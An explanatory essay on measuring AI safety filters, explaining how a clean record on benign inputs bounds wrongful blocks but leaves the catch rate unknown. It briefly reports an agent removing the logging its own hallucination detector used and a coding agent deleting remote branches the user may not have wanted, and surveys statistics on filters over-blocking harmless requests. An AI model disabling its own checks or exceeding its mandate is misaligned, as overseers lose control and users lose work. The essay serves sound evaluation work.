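# What a safety filter's clean record on benign inputs does and does not show

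## What a safety filter does and the two errors it can make

A safety filter is a component that allows or blocks, on safety grounds, an input (a question typed into a chatbot), an output (the chatbot's answer) or an action that a program is about to take. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a gate. Some filters are small machine-learning models trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Others are general-purpose language models with written instructions to answer "block" or "allow", and a few are mathematical checks that involve no machine learning.

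A safety filter replaces a judgement that would take too much time or computation to make every time. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, defines a gate in this way. An "oracle", such as an exhaustive simulation, determines whether a change to a system is safe, and the gate is a less demanding test that runs in its place. In one experiment in the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the oracle took 410 milliseconds per change and the gate took 0.01 milliseconds. The filter's result can differ from the judgement it replaces in two ways: it can block something that should have passed, or it can let through something that should have been blocked.

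Wrongful blocks are easier to notice than wrongful passes, because a user can complain about being blocked, while a wrongful pass looks like a success from the outside. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this point about wrongful passes by the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work.

### Three filters

Anthropic runs automated classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the system sends the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85%.

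Claude Code is a programming agent that runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that gives or refuses permission in the user's place. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. It should block actions like one in Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on the remote server, which the user may not have intended.

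Some AI agents rewrite their own instructions and tool rules, and an acceptance gate keeps or discards each edit. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) compares ten rules for such gates. The simplest rule keeps an edit if the new version solves more tasks than the old one, so it tests only performance. Stricter rules also reject an edit if the agent then does harm that it did not do before, such as logging in with somebody else's credentials. Only gates that use these stricter rules are safety filters. The paper also cites a real example of harm from self-editing, in which an agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on.

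### Four outcomes, two of them errors

Every item that reaches a filter is either benign, meaning the filter should pass it, or harmful, meaning the filter should block it. The filter then passes or blocks the item, which gives four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the number of items in each.

| | Filter passes it | Filter blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign input** | *a*: correct pass | *b*: wrongful block |
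| **Harmful input** | *c*: miss | *d*: catch |

The filter's behaviour determines the column, but the row depends on how the test inputs were labelled, usually by people or a second model, and labels can be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for unsafe prompts, attributes a notable portion of its apparent wrongful blocks to questionable labels, citing prompts about covert poisoning or planned theft that the benchmark had labelled safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on another input classifier, reports that most of its apparent misses were also labelling mistakes. Both papers may well be right, but these corrections make the filters look better, and in each case the filter's own developers made them.

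Whether an input belongs in the benign row sometimes depends on circumstances that the label leaves out. In one run by So and colleagues, a gate let through three successive deletions of safety rules without detecting any new harm. The resulting agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the language model used in the gate's tests, and in 57.5% of runs with a weaker model. Labelling those edits by their effect on the stronger model would have put all three in the benign row.

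A miss can expose the system behind the filter to an attack, while a wrongful block mainly makes the system less useful. Sometimes the loss is slight. In Claude Code, the agent typically has to make one more attempt by another route. Developers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The Claude Code classifier runs a fast stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, and then a slower stage that re-examines whatever the fast one flagged. The fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding the slow stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

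That trade-off makes a fall in blocks hard to interpret by itself. The 85% drop in Fable 5's biology fallbacks could come from a classifier that is better at distinguishing benign from harmful content, more permissive, or both. Anthropic attributes the drop to better discrimination and checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

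### Three rates and their denominators

The three rates below summarise the table. P(blocked | harmful) means the probability that the filter blocks an input, given that the input is harmful.

- **False-block rate** = P(blocked | benign) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)
- **Miss rate** = P(passed | harmful) = *c* / (*c* + *d*)
- **Catch rate** = P(blocked | harmful) = *d* / (*c* + *d*) = 1 − miss rate

The false-block rate uses only the top row of the table, while the miss rate and the catch rate use only the bottom row. Adding benign inputs, however many, doesn't change *c* or *d*, so it doesn't change the miss rate.

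Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply this separation in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. Their filter is a general-purpose language model, and they search for the written instructions that let through the most benign requests while keeping the miss rate under a chosen limit. They reserve labelled examples for checking candidate instructions and split these examples by label, benign or malicious. One of their two methods certifies each candidate's miss rate using only the malicious examples, because the miss rate doesn't depend on the benign ones. It uses the benign examples only at the end, to pick the most permissive of the instructions that met the limit.

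Combining benign and dangerous actions into one accuracy figure hides errors, as in the Claude Code results. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and the 17% miss rate on 52 dangerous actions, also from real sessions. If all 10,000 ordinary actions count as benign, the filter made about 40 wrongful blocks and about 9 misses. That is about 49 errors in 10,052 decisions, or 99.5% accuracy. A filter that allowed every action would have made 52 errors, and its accuracy would also round to 99.5%.

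Anthropic explains that the dangerous set is small because each entry requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Ordinary actions accumulate on their own, which is one reason tests of filters tend to have many benign inputs and few harmful ones.

A test can also measure misses but not false blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 143 of the commands. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, for a catch rate of 89% and a miss rate of 11%. Since every command in the comparison was dangerous, it yields no false-block rate, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on reporting both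 error rates because a gate that rejects everything or accepts everything can look perfect when only one is reported.

Each rate also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The version of the Claude Code classifier that missed 17% of the real dangerous actions missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. A later version missed 7% of the attacks built by Apollo Research, acting as a red team (people or programs that look for harmful inputs a filter passes), and Anthropic warns against taking that 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. False-block rates also vary with the inputs. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that combine images and text, tested on three kinds of benign input chosen to resemble harmful ones. The detector wrongly flagged 18% (40 of 218) of the hardest kind, innocent questions containing alarming words.

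### One name, two meanings

In statistics, the "positive" is the thing a test looks for. Most work on safety filters treats harm as the positive, just as disease is the positive in a medical test. A blocked harmful input is then a true positive, and a blocked benign input is a false positive. *GLiGuard*, *SelfGuard* and *HaloGuard 1.0* all follow this usage. Some authors treat safety as the positive instead, which changes the meaning of every term containing "positive" or "negative".

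| Rate | Names when harm is the positive | Names when safety is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | true-positive rate, sensitivity, recall | true-negative rate, specificity |
| Miss rate | false-negative rate | false-positive rate |
| False-block rate | false-positive rate | false-negative rate |
| Share of benign inputs passed | true-negative rate, specificity | true-positive rate, sensitivity, recall |

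Scrivens uses the convention in the right-hand column. In both papers on gates for self-improving systems, the "true positive rate" is the share of *safe* changes that the gate accepts. One table in Scrivens's experimental paper lists 500 of 500 changes accepted and a true positive rate of 1.0. That 1.0 means that the gate rejected no safe change, though a reader used to the more common convention would take it to mean that the gate caught every dangerous one.

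The same reversal occurs in network security. *immUNITY* (2026) describes a filter that identifies benign traffic so that the system can inspect it less closely, and reports 98% recall and 93% precision. The recall is the share of benign traffic that the filter labelled benign, not the share of attacks it caught. The precision is the share of traffic labelled benign that was actually benign, so it is calculated from a column of the table rather than a row. Precision therefore changes with the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful, even when the filter's error rates on benign and harmful inputs stay the same.

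Names that describe the filter's action are clearer. "False acceptance" means passing something harmful under either convention, and Scrivens uses it for the miss rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues speak of false accepts and false rejects, and Jawad and colleagues of missed attacks and the benign pass rate. Symbols are less helpful, because Bhardwaj and colleagues write α for the miss rate itself, while Jawad and colleagues write α for the highest miss rate that a user will tolerate. Where a paper leaves the convention unclear, it helps to apply its definition of "true-positive rate" to a filter that passes everything. The result is 0 if harm is the positive class and 1 if safety is.

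### A filter that passes 1,000 benign requests

Suppose a developer gives a new filter 1,000 benign requests and it lets them all through. This is a clean benign record. In the table, *a* is 1,000, *b* is 0, and the bottom row is empty because the test included no harmful requests.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, a classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to detect harmful intent. The paper reports HERALD's true-negative rate, the share of benign prompts it passes, on seven collections of benign prompts. The rate was 100% on a collection of programming prompts and another of school mathematics problems with each of the four language models tested. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, it ranged from 93.9% to 97.1%.

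A filter can have a clean record on benign inputs and still fail to stop harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which two real filters blocked no benign inputs and none of 100 harmful ones. The question is what anyone can conclude from the 1,000 passes about how often the filter will block benign requests in future and how often it will stop harmful ones.

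## How to bound wrongful blocks from a clean benign record

A tester can use the 1,000 passes to put an upper bound on the filter's false-block rate, though they provide no evidence about misses. A filter that wrongly blocks one benign request in 100 would almost never let 1,000 through in a row. But one that wrongly blocks one in 10,000 would do so about nine times out of ten, so the record doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

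### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the filter blocks a benign request. If the requests are independent, the filter passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 requests, that probability is about 0.00004 when *p* is 1% and about 0.37 when *p* is 0.1%. A clean record on 1,000 benign requests makes a false-block rate of 1% very hard to believe but leaves 0.1% quite plausible.

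Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean record would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of three is a shortcut that needs no calculator. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The rule comes from taking logarithms of the first equation, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

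| Benign inputs, all passed | Rule of three, 3/*n* | Exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.030% |

The filter in the running example has a false-block rate of at most about 0.3%. If it handles 100,000 benign requests a day, the record is compatible with 300 wrongful blocks a day. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 benign inputs without a block. A single block among the 1,000 benign inputs would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

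The "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this filter's rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability would require some view of what the rate was likely to be before the test. The bound also assumes that the inputs are a random sample of the relevant traffic, that near-copies don't inflate the count, and that the developer didn't adjust the filter until these inputs passed.

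### Where the rule comes from

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule of three in a medical journal in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 paper by Louis. They revisit an example from the 1983 article about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. An older agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, 12 times the older agent's known risk, so the clean record can't show that the new agent is safer.

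The same arithmetic applies to replacing one filter with another. If the old filter wrongly blocks 0.15% of benign requests, the new one must process about 2,000 benign requests without blocking any to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They applied it to well-known published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a procedure as "the method of choice" based on a single series like these.

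### When a ceiling is the wrong number

The rule of three gives a worst case, but some decisions need a best estimate. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes one involving Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. A new screening test flagged her for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test had flagged none of the 13,000 babies screened before her. Her parents wanted to know whether she was ill or the test's first false alarm, the medical counterpart of a wrongful block.

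The chance that Casey had the disorder depended almost entirely on the test's false-positive rate. If the rate was zero, as the record suggested at face value, she certainly had it. If the rate was at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance was 1.7%. The record was compatible with any chance from 1.7% to 100%, a range too wide to help the family.

Smith and his co-authors used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior distribution describing how likely each possible rate seemed before testing, then updates it with the results. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries roughly the same information as having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials, and *n* further trials without an event turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). After consulting the test's developers, the team chose Beta(1, 999), equivalent to one false alarm in 1,000 tests. The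 13,000 negative results lowered the estimated false-alarm rate to 1 in 14,000, which put Casey's chance of having the disorder at 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy.

With the same prior, the filter that passed 1,000 benign requests has an estimated false-block rate of 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, and the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%. That limit is half the rule-of-three bound because the prior carries as much weight as the test. Giving the prior that much weight is reasonable if it rests on, say, long experience with an earlier version of the filter. An outsider has less reason to accept the prior if the filter's developer chose it.

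An analyst can try to avoid this problem with a default, or "noninformative", prior, meant to express no opinion. Winkler and colleagues object that the standard defaults disagree with one another when the event has never occurred. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a bound of about 3/(*n* + 1), almost identical to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0% and near 100%. For 1,000 clean passes, it gives a bound of about 0.19%, compared with about 0.3% for the uniform prior. Priors that put even more weight near the two ends can give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the test had produced many blocks, but with none, much of the answer comes from the prior.

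They also warn that a figure that is cautious in one calculation can be risky in another. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate made Casey's test look less reliable, which made it easier to dismiss a warning about a serious disease. Someone who assumed a false-block rate of 0.3% when deciding whether to investigate a filter's first block would make the same mistake. The rule of three is better for a published claim because any reader can check it from *n* alone. A Bayesian estimate with a stated prior is more useful for deciding what to do about a particular block.

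In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose a simpler best estimate, 2/(5*n*), which comes to 0.04% for 1,000 clean passes. They intend it for comparisons. In one of their examples, a hospital had two incidents in about 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%, and then none in 125 insertions after a change of procedure. For those 125 insertions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, while their formula gives 0.32%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But 125 insertions are too few to support that conclusion, because even at the old rate the hospital would have had no incidents about 61% of the time.

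### Two published bounds, two formulas

Two papers from 2026 apply a bound of this kind to the right quantity, the false-block rate. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) presents a filter that sits in front of a web application and blocks requests for data the user has no right to see. A traffic generator simulated users with different roles and sent 1,732 benign requests to three applications. The filter blocked none, and Ndebugre gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22%.

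*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested AgentRedGuard, a classifier that reads what an AI agent's tools return, such as emails or customer records, and looks for instructions an attacker has hidden there. It flagged none of 110 realistic benign items, and the paper reports an interval of 0 to 2.7% for the rate of wrongful flags. Another developer's classifier wrongly flagged 13.6% of the same items, so the items can trigger wrongful blocks. AgentRedGuard flagged one item in a second collection of 404 synthetic benign items. Even with that wrongful flag, the second test gives a tighter upper bound, about 1.2%, because it was larger.

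The two published bounds come from different formulas. Dingeto and Leeney used the rule of three, which gives 3/110, or 2.7%. Ndebugre's bound of 0.22% for 1,732 requests matches the Wilson interval, which the paper uses for its other intervals. The rule of three would give 0.17%.

A clean record requires special methods because the interval in most introductory textbooks fails when the observed rate is zero. That interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from the observed rate. When the rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the commonly used approximations can't be applied to clinical studies with no adverse events, and that researchers often report no interval for such studies.

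Wilson's method calculates the standard error from each candidate rate *p* instead and keeps every *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the condition is *p*² ≤ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

A third option is the two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. With no blocks, the lower limit is zero anyway, so splitting the error only raises the upper limit, to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*.

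| Clean record | One-sided exact | Two-sided exact | Wilson | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard, 0 of 110 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Running example, 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% | |
| BACGUARD, 0 of 1,732 | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

All these figures are valid, but the Wilson and two-sided limits are more demanding. A filter with a true wrongful-block rate of 0.38% would pass 1,000 benign inputs in a row only about 2% of the time, compared with the 5% allowed by the one-sided bound. A developer who only wants to claim that the rate is "at most" some figure can use the one-sided bound. Naming the method matters because a reader could otherwise mistake a change of formula for a difference of about a quarter between two filters.

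### A different model behind the same filter

The bound applies only to the filter exactly as the developer tested it. In one version of BACGUARD, a single language model makes every decision. That version wrongly blocked 64 of 600 benign requests with Anthropic's small Haiku model, 3 of 600 with the larger Sonnet model, and 30 of 60 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model.

The version with the clean record on 1,732 requests is a hybrid in which fixed rules settle most requests and a language model handles the few that remain. In a separate test, the hybrid blocked no benign requests with Haiku or Sonnet, but it blocked 3 of 600 (0.5%) with Opus, the largest of the three, because that model too readily flagged leaks in the application's responses. That rate is more than twice the published bound. However, the 600 decisions came from a much smaller set of requests, each repeated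 30 times, so they are weaker evidence than 600 different requests would be. Upgrading to a more capable model can thus introduce wrongful blocks, and a developer who changes the model, the threshold or the instructions has to run the benign test again.

### Benign inputs of another kind

The bound also applies only to the kind of benign input tested. Ndebugre acknowledges that scripts generated the 1,732 requests and that real traffic is needed to check rare legitimate cases. In one such case, an administrator created a task in a project-management application and shared it with a colleague. A simple rule that only owners may open a task would wrongly block the colleague. BACGUARD reads the sharing records and allows the request, but simulated traffic in which people open only their own tasks would not have tested how it handles shared ones.

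AgentRedGuard's 110 items may have a similar gap. Dingeto and Leeney took the items from runs without footers, yet they list "governance footers" among the surface signs of attack that a small classifier can learn. Genuine company emails often end in a compliance notice, and the 2.7% bound doesn't cover emails that do.

Even an ordinary filter's rate of wrongful blocks can vary widely between kinds of input. *PGuard* (2026) describes a family of filters for text and images. On two collections of benign prompts that researchers use to measure over-blocking, one version wrongly blocked an average of 6.1% and the others 13.6% to 15.4%. On benign text queries from real traffic, the averages were 3.7% to 5.1%, and on queries that combined text and images they were 0.6% or less.

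Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found a far greater difference. Schwarz built a filter for each of five language models. Each filter turns the model's internal activity into a score and blocks any request that scores above a threshold, which Schwarz set to catch about 95% of a sample of harmful requests and then kept fixed. Each filter wrongly blocked between zero and three of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test collection. Three of the five blocked none, which puts an upper limit of 1.5% on each one's rate of wrongful blocks by the two-sided exact method.

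Schwarz then gave the same filters 70 harmless requests, each matched with a harmful request on the same topic. The filters had to distinguish, for example, between deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Each filter wrongly blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The filter built on Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69, though it had blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts.

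The 1.5% limit was valid for prompts like those in XSTest. The collapse probably happened because Schwarz had trained the filters to separate a collection of harmful requests from a collection of everyday instructions. Those collections differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so a filter could separate them largely by recognising dangerous subjects. Language models wrote the matched requests and Schwarz labelled them by hand. An automated judge that saw each request alone agreed with 94.2% of the labels across the study's four matched collections, so mislabelling can't account for much of the result.

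Schwarz also trained 15 filters on the same data with other methods. None of them blocked any XSTest prompts, and they wrongly blocked between 0% and 21% of the 70 matched requests, though they caught far fewer of the harmful ones. In total, 18 filters blocked no XSTest prompts, but their false-block rates on the matched requests ranged from 0% to 98.6%.

### One toolkit, 0% and 98.4%

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications that use language models, shows a similar contrast across tests by different people. In March 2026, *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, by the blogger zihaoliu, tested it on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a zombie process in Linux. The toolkit blocked 0 of 241, which puts the false-block rate for such questions below about 1.2%.

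*AgentTrust* (2026) presents a competitor to NeMo Guardrails that filters the commands AI agents run, and a test set of 630 commands, 188 of them safe. The results table at Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)* (2026) lists a false-positive rate of 98.4% for NeMo Guardrails on that set, which corresponds to 185 of the 188 safe commands. NeMo Guardrails missed no dangerous commands, but a filter that blocked every command would have the same result.

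The contrast doesn't isolate a cause, because the tests differed in almost every respect. In zihaoliu's test, the toolkit ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions that expressly permitted words with a harmless second meaning. In the other, it ran on DeepSeek-V3 and judged commands instead of chat. The more likely cause is that checks designed for conversation were applied to commands. A weak model is probably not the explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 without the toolkit wrongly blocked only 3.2% of the same safe commands.

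Winkler and colleagues criticise default priors for putting half their probability on rates above 50%. That much weight on high rates is absurd for a contrast agent, but not for a filter about to receive an unfamiliar kind of input.

A tester can guard against this by counting each kind of benign input separately. Suppose 970 of the 1,000 benign requests in the running example were everyday questions and 30 came from security researchers. The bound of 0.3% holds for traffic with the same mixture. For requests from security researchers alone, the bound is 9.5%, and a company that sells the filter to a security team should quote that figure. Detecting a failure as severe as the one in Schwarz's study takes even fewer inputs, because ten clean passes on a given kind of request are enough to bound its false-block rate below 26%.

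## Why the same record leaves the catch rate unknown

The test in the running example included no harmful requests, so the 1,000 clean passes would have been equally likely whether the filter caught every harmful request or none.

### The catch rate is missing from the formula

Let *p* be the false-block rate, as before, and let *s* be the catch rate. If the requests are independent, the probability of the test result is

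P(1,000 passes | *p*, *s*) = (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The catch rate *s* appears on the left but not on the right, so for any given false-block rate, the result is as probable with a catch rate of 0% as with one of 99%. The likelihood, which is this probability treated as a function of the unknown rates, is therefore flat in *s*.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior (beliefs after the test) is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood:

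posterior(*p*, *s*) ∝ prior(*p*, *s*) × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If learning one rate would not change a tester's opinion about the other, the prior splits into prior(*p*) × prior(*s*), and the likelihood changes only the part about *p*. The posterior for the catch rate, *s*, is therefore the same as its prior. A tester who began with a uniform prior for the catch rate would estimate it at 50%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%, both before and after the test. If the filter were then given ten harmful requests and blocked them all, the estimate would rise to 92%.

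A detector with a single record on benign inputs can also have very different catch rates for different kinds of harmful input. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats language models' refusals as a detector of harm. The models refused 64.8% of harmful prompts with superficial changes of wording, but only 4.7% of those that used persuasion.

### A filter that passes everything

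A filter that passes every input would have a catch rate of zero, yet its record on benign inputs would be clean however many it was given.

A filter that passes every request will pass 1,000 benign requests in a row with probability 1. A good filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of benign ones will do so with probability 0.37. The clean record is therefore about 2.7 times as likely with the useless filter as with the good one.

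The 2.7 is a likelihood ratio. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) explains that this is the factor that converts prior odds into posterior odds. Suppose a company is 90% sure that it has installed the good filter and sees a 10% chance that an installation error is letting everything through. After 1,000 clean passes, it should be only 77% sure that the filter is working, and after 3,000, only 31% sure. Its confidence should fall because a disconnected filter would never wrongly block an input, while a good filter would probably have done so by then.

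The ratio of 2.7 comes entirely from the good filter's occasional wrongful blocks. If the good filter never blocked a benign request, the ratio would be exactly 1. It can't fall below 1 for any filter, because a filter that passes everything is certain to have a clean record. A clean record on benign inputs is therefore never evidence against the possibility that a filter passes everything.

The comparison covers only two possible catch rates, and a filter's actual rate could be anywhere between them, so a clean record doesn't show that the filter probably passes everything. Mayo calls it a fallacy to accept a hypothesis just because one rival does worse when other hypotheses are possible.

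### How raising the threshold produces a clean record

Schwarz's filters block inputs that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold in a filter of this kind blocks fewer benign inputs but lets more harmful ones through.

Suppose the scores of benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by 2. For a threshold *t*, the two rates are

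*p* = 1 − Φ(*t*)

*s* = 1 − Φ(*t* − 2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

| Threshold | False-block rate | Catch rate | Chance of 1,000 clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | practically zero |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 37% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 4% | 90% |

With these score distributions, if a developer raises the threshold until the filter blocks nothing in the benign test, the filter will miss most harmful inputs. A false-block rate below 0.3%, the bound from 1,000 clean passes, implies a catch rate below about 23%. If the distributions were five standard deviations apart instead of two, the filter could catch 97% of harmful inputs at a false-block rate of 0.1%. A developer can't tell from benign scores alone how far apart the distributions are.

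Real classifiers show a similar trade-off. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tested a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At its default threshold, it caught an average of 76.9% of harmful items across nine test sets and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to limit wrongful flags to 5% of safe items, it caught 46.0% of harmful ones, and at a 1% limit it caught 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, it caught 40.0% at that limit. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes, so the classifier was often as confident when wrong as when right, and a higher threshold couldn't separate its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

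Two filters with the same limit on wrongful blocks can also have very different catch rates. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier, which has the same name, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Yet their F1 scores on user requests, which combine the catch rate with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), were almost identical at 88.8% and 88.5%.

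The same change that improves a filter's benign record can also lower its catch rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model and left the probe unchanged. After an update from one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct to the next, wrongful flags fell to about a twentieth of their previous rate, and the catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. An engineer who repeated only the benign test would have recorded a large improvement. In each of ten other cases, wrongful flags at least doubled and the catch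 rate rose.

Retraining a filter doesn't necessarily remove the trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes six rounds of added training data and one change to the training objective. The retrained filter repeatedly caught more disguised harmful requests but also wrongly blocked more disguised benign ones, or did less of both.

### Does a clean record show that the developer is competent?

The best reply to the flat-likelihood argument is that a team able to build a filter with no wrongful blocks in 1,000 requests has probably also worked hard on catching harmful requests, while a careless team would do badly at both. If so, the wrongful-block rate and the catch rate are linked, and a clean record should raise the estimated catch rate.

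This reasoning can be valid because it treats beliefs about the two rates as dependent. But its strength depends entirely on the link between the rates that someone assumed before the test. For example, two people might both start with an expected catch rate of 70%, and each might think the filter is equally likely to be one of two types.

| Assumed link | First type | Second type | Expected catch rate after 1,000 clean passes |
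|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: good developers do well on both rates | blocks 0.1% of benign, catches 90% | blocks 1% of benign, catches 50% | 90% |
| Strictness: filters that block little catch little | blocks 0.1% of benign, catches 50% | blocks 1% of benign, catches 90% | 50% |

Both people agree that the clean record all but rules out the type of filter that blocks 1% of benign requests. One then raises the expected catch rate and the other lowers it, each by 20 points. The benign test provides no evidence about which of them has assumed the right link between blocking benign requests and catching harmful ones.

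Studies of language models' own refusals provide some evidence about whether a filter's benign record predicts its catch rate, although a model that refuses requests differs from a separate filter. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, but with only 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the best benign record, refusing only 0.26% of benign prompts, but it gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with rates of 0.80% and 0.16%.

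A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), also found no significant correlation between safety violations and refusals of benign instructions across 72 models. Within single model families, however, the correlation was strongly negative, at −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models. The versions that refused fewer benign instructions tended to commit more violations. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a trade-off across the models it tested, with a correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and refusals of benign questions.

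None of these studies supports the assumption that a filter with few wrongful refusals also has few misses, and two found that filters with fewer wrongful refusals tended to miss more. The within-family result matters most to a company choosing between versions of one developer's filter, because the developer's competence is much the same for each version.

A customer may still have good reason to trust a developer whose earlier filters caught most attacks. The customer would have that reason even without the 1,000 benign passes, because it comes from tests of the earlier filters on harmful inputs.

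### What the record adds once the catch rate is known

Testing a filter only on harmful inputs would instead leave unknown how often it blocks benign ones. A filter that blocks everything is certain to block 100 harmful requests in a row, while a good filter with a 95% catch rate would do so only 0.6% of the time. A perfect record on 100 harmful requests therefore favours the filter that blocks everything by about 169 to 1.

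A single benign request that passes shows that the filter doesn't block everything. A long benign record also rules out a filter that blocks a large share of requests at random. Ruling out a filter that passes everything takes only one blocked harmful request.

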